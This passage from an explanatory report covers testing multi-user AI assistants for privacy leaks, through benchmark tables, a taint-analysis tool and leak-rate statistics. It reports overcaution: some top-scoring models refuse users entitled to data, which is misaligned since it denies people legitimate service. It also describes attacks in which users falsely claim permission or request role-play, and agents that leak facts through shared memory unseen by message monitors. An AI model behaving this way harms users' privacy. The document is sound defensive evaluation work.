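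| Model | Inappropriate, single agent | Inappropriate, centralised | Inappropriate, decentralised | Wrong user, centralised | Wrong user, decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.5% | 57.9% | 47.5% | 25.0% | 33.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 24.8% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.0% | 22.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 11.9% |
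| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 16.1% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 16.6% | 13.1% |

Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in any run, so these rates can be higher than the rates for a single run. For example, a fact that leaks in 10% of runs has a 27% chance of leaking at least once in three independent runs.

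The benchmark is also somewhat stricter than people. Its judgements about appropriateness matched the majority view of human annotators in 86.5% of cases, and in 80 of the 81 disagreements the majority would have allowed something that the benchmark forbids.

The table has no "wrong user" figure for the single agent because the benchmark fixes it at 100%, since all the users share an agent that can read everything. PiSAs therefore can't show whether a shared assistant repeats Ben's facts to Ana or withholds them. It can show only how well the assistant judges what a task requires.

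Dividing the information among agents reduced most leaks, but the agents missed much of what they needed. GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 97.0% of the appropriate facts as a single agent and 53.9% in the decentralised design. With every model and design, at least 79.6% of runs leaked something or missed a required fact.

The memory experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol and gave agents no memory, private notes, a shared store, or both. In the decentralised design, giving agents both private notes and a shared store raised the share of appropriate facts they gathered by 14 to 25 percentage points. Under the strictest privacy instruction, it also cut inappropriate facts in messages between agents from 9.9% to 6.4%. But restricted facts reached the wrong user much more often, with the rate rising from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the instruction. The agents had stopped asking each other for facts and were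 reading them in memory instead, so a tester who compared only the messages would have concluded that memory improved privacy.

PiSAs also shows that the choice of planted facts affects how hard a leak test is. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to useful information and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant but weren't. Planting the reason Ben can't attend a meeting is therefore a much harder test than planting his cat's name, which would make almost any assistant look safe.

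All the users in PiSAs cooperate, and nobody tries to extract a secret. The benchmark also clears memory after each run, so its memory results cover leaks within one task but not leaks from one task to the next.

### Muses-Bench: guarding a salary database

Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released with *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* in April 2026 and have since revised, includes users who try to get protected information. In its access-control scenario, the guarded salary database described earlier, simulated users with and without permission ask questions over several rounds. Some of those without permission falsely claim to have it or ask the model to play a role. The privacy score measures how well the model avoids disclosing protected information to users without permission, and the utility score measures how well it serves users who have permission. The table ranks all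 26 models by privacy, with both scores out of 100.

| Model | Privacy | Utility | Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | Llama-3-70B | 91.3 | 86.6 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 99.6 | 60.1 | Qwen3-4B-IT | 91.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.6 | 60.3 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | Grok-4.1-Fast | 89.4 | 89.0 |
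| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | GLM-4.5-Air | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.6 | 74.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 97.0 | 72.8 | Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.7 | 64.4 | GPT-5-Nano | 87.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.9 | 57.9 | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.9 | 78.2 | Llama-3-8B | 82.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 92.6 | 89.7 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.7 | 69.5 |
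| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3 | 61.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Several models near the top protect data partly by refusing people who are entitled to it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed anything it shouldn't have, but its utility score was only 60.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest utility score and the lowest privacy score. GLM-5.3 scored above 92 on both, so the two goals don't have to conflict this much. A firm that tests only for leaks would miss the difference between GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it should also count how often Chen gets the salary when entitled to it.

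Privacy scores generally fell as conversations went on, most steeply in the first six rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth. With only one question per session, Sonnet 5 would have looked nearly perfect. The paired test should therefore include some long sessions in which Ana keeps returning to the subject.

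Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the users, and real colleagues may be more or less persistent than it was. The scenario also tests the judgement of a model that has the secret. A context filter that withheld the salary from Ben's sessions would make most of this judgement unnecessary.

### Searching the code for shared data

Running the assistant can reveal only leaks that happen during the test. Sen and Liu (2026), in *Detecting Data Leaks in Multi-User LLM Apps via Automated User-Scoped Taint Analysis*, propose a tool, Access Flow Guard (AFG), that examines the program's code without running it. Their example is a calendar assistant written for one person but installed on a server that two people use. It caches each answer under the text of the question, so if user A asks "What is my first event today?" and user B then asks the same question, the program returns A's answer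 to B.

AFG analyses the code in three steps:

1. It finds the functions that receive user input by comparing the program's code with a list drawn from open-source assistants, and tags each input with its user.
2. It works out which data each variable could refer to, and passes the tags along whenever the code copies, stores or loads that data. It repeats this until no tags change.
3. It reports every place that data from two different users can reach.

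T_A(p) is the set of data tagged with user A that a reference p in the program could reach. AFG gives a warning when T_A(p) and T_B(p) are both non-empty. In the calendar program, this happens at the cache.

So far, Sen and Liu have tested the tracking and the warnings only on a simplified version of this program, with a list of user inputs that they wrote by hand. AFG found all three shared objects in about 150 milliseconds, with no false alarms. One small example is weak evidence of how it would perform on a real assistant. Sen and Liu plan to add two stages that run the program to check whether each warning is a real leak. They also plan to test AFG on 10 to 12 open-source programs, partly by inserting known leaks and checking whether it reports them.

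An overlap also isn't always a leak. AFG doesn't yet account for permission checks made while the program runs, so it could warn about the office calendar, which everyone may read. It treats a model's output as containing everything in the input, which is the safe rule again but will cause false alarms wherever users share a context. It can also miss leaks in code that handles memory directly or calls libraries in other languages. Its main advantage is that it can find a shared cache even if no tester thinks to have two people ask the same question.

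### Refusals, response times and shared infrastructure

Comparing the wording of ordinary replies can miss side channels. Suppose Ana asks whether there is a complaint about Ben. If the assistant answers "I can't share that" when a complaint exists and "I found nothing" when none does, the refusal reveals that there is a complaint. The tester should run the question with the forbidden record present and with it absent, and treat any consistent difference as a leak. Fixed text for both cases is easier to check than refusals written by the model, because the model may apologise slightly more often when the record is present.

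A cache can leak information even if it never returns another person's text. If Ana and Ben share a cache and Ana gets a fast response to a question about the Halden Clinic, she may infer that someone has already asked about it.

Response times vary, so this test needs many runs. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds and the cache saves 0.1 seconds. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.16 seconds, which is larger than the saving. With 400 runs of each, it falls to about 0.035 seconds, small enough to detect the saving. Giving each audience its own cache removes this channel but makes the assistant repeat more work.

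Accounts that share no memory or cache may still depend on the same backend services. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported that data could pass between separate ChatGPT accounts through shared infrastructure. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had decommissioned the internal service involved.

A firm that rents an assistant can't inspect the provider's internal services, and its own paired tests are unlikely to find a flaw of this kind. It can ask the provider what tests it runs for leaks between accounts. It can also limit the damage from a leak by connecting fewer services, since each connected app adds to the data at risk, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* points out.

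### How many clean runs are enough

If each run leaks independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean test rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate it still allows is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. The last column below shows what that rate would mean over 200 exchanges, which a busy team could reach within days.

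| Clean runs | Highest leak rate still allowed | Chance of at least one leak in 200 exchanges at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 79 | 3.7% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

Even a low leak rate can make a leak likely over many exchanges. At 0.5% per exchange, the chance of at least one leak in 200 exchanges is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

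The formula applies only to independent random trials. Liu's 79 clean scenarios were not a random sample of conversations, so the 3.7% limit does not apply to that system's true leak rate. The scenarios tested whether software applied a fixed rule, and one run can show this for a given case.

Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks 100 times each and finds no leaks. If each task either always leaks or never does, the 3,000 runs provide only 30 independent results, and up to 9.5% of similar tasks could still leak. The firm needs repeated runs of many different tasks, drawn from the work people really do. But a person trying to learn the salary will look for questions that no random sample contains.

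A judge's errors also affect the count. With *AgentLeak*'s false-alarm rate of 6.2%, 3,000 harmless runs would produce about 186 flags, and someone would have to review them before the test could show zero leaks. Missed leaks matter less. If the judge catches 92.6% of leaks, 3,000 runs without a confirmed leak allow a true leak rate of up to 0.11%, compared with 0.10% for a perfect judge.

Detecting a change in the model's answers can take far more runs than finding a copied fact. In the earlier example, the assistant told Ben there was money for another hire in 70% of runs at one salary and 40% at another. Twenty runs at each salary would often be too few to detect this difference, but 100 would be enough. If the rates were 50% and 52%, the tester would need about 9,800 runs at each salary for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

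It therefore makes sense to compare contexts first and save most of the repeated runs for cases where private text has to reach the model. Any change to the model, the tools or the memory software can introduce a new leak, so the firm has to rerun the tests after each one.
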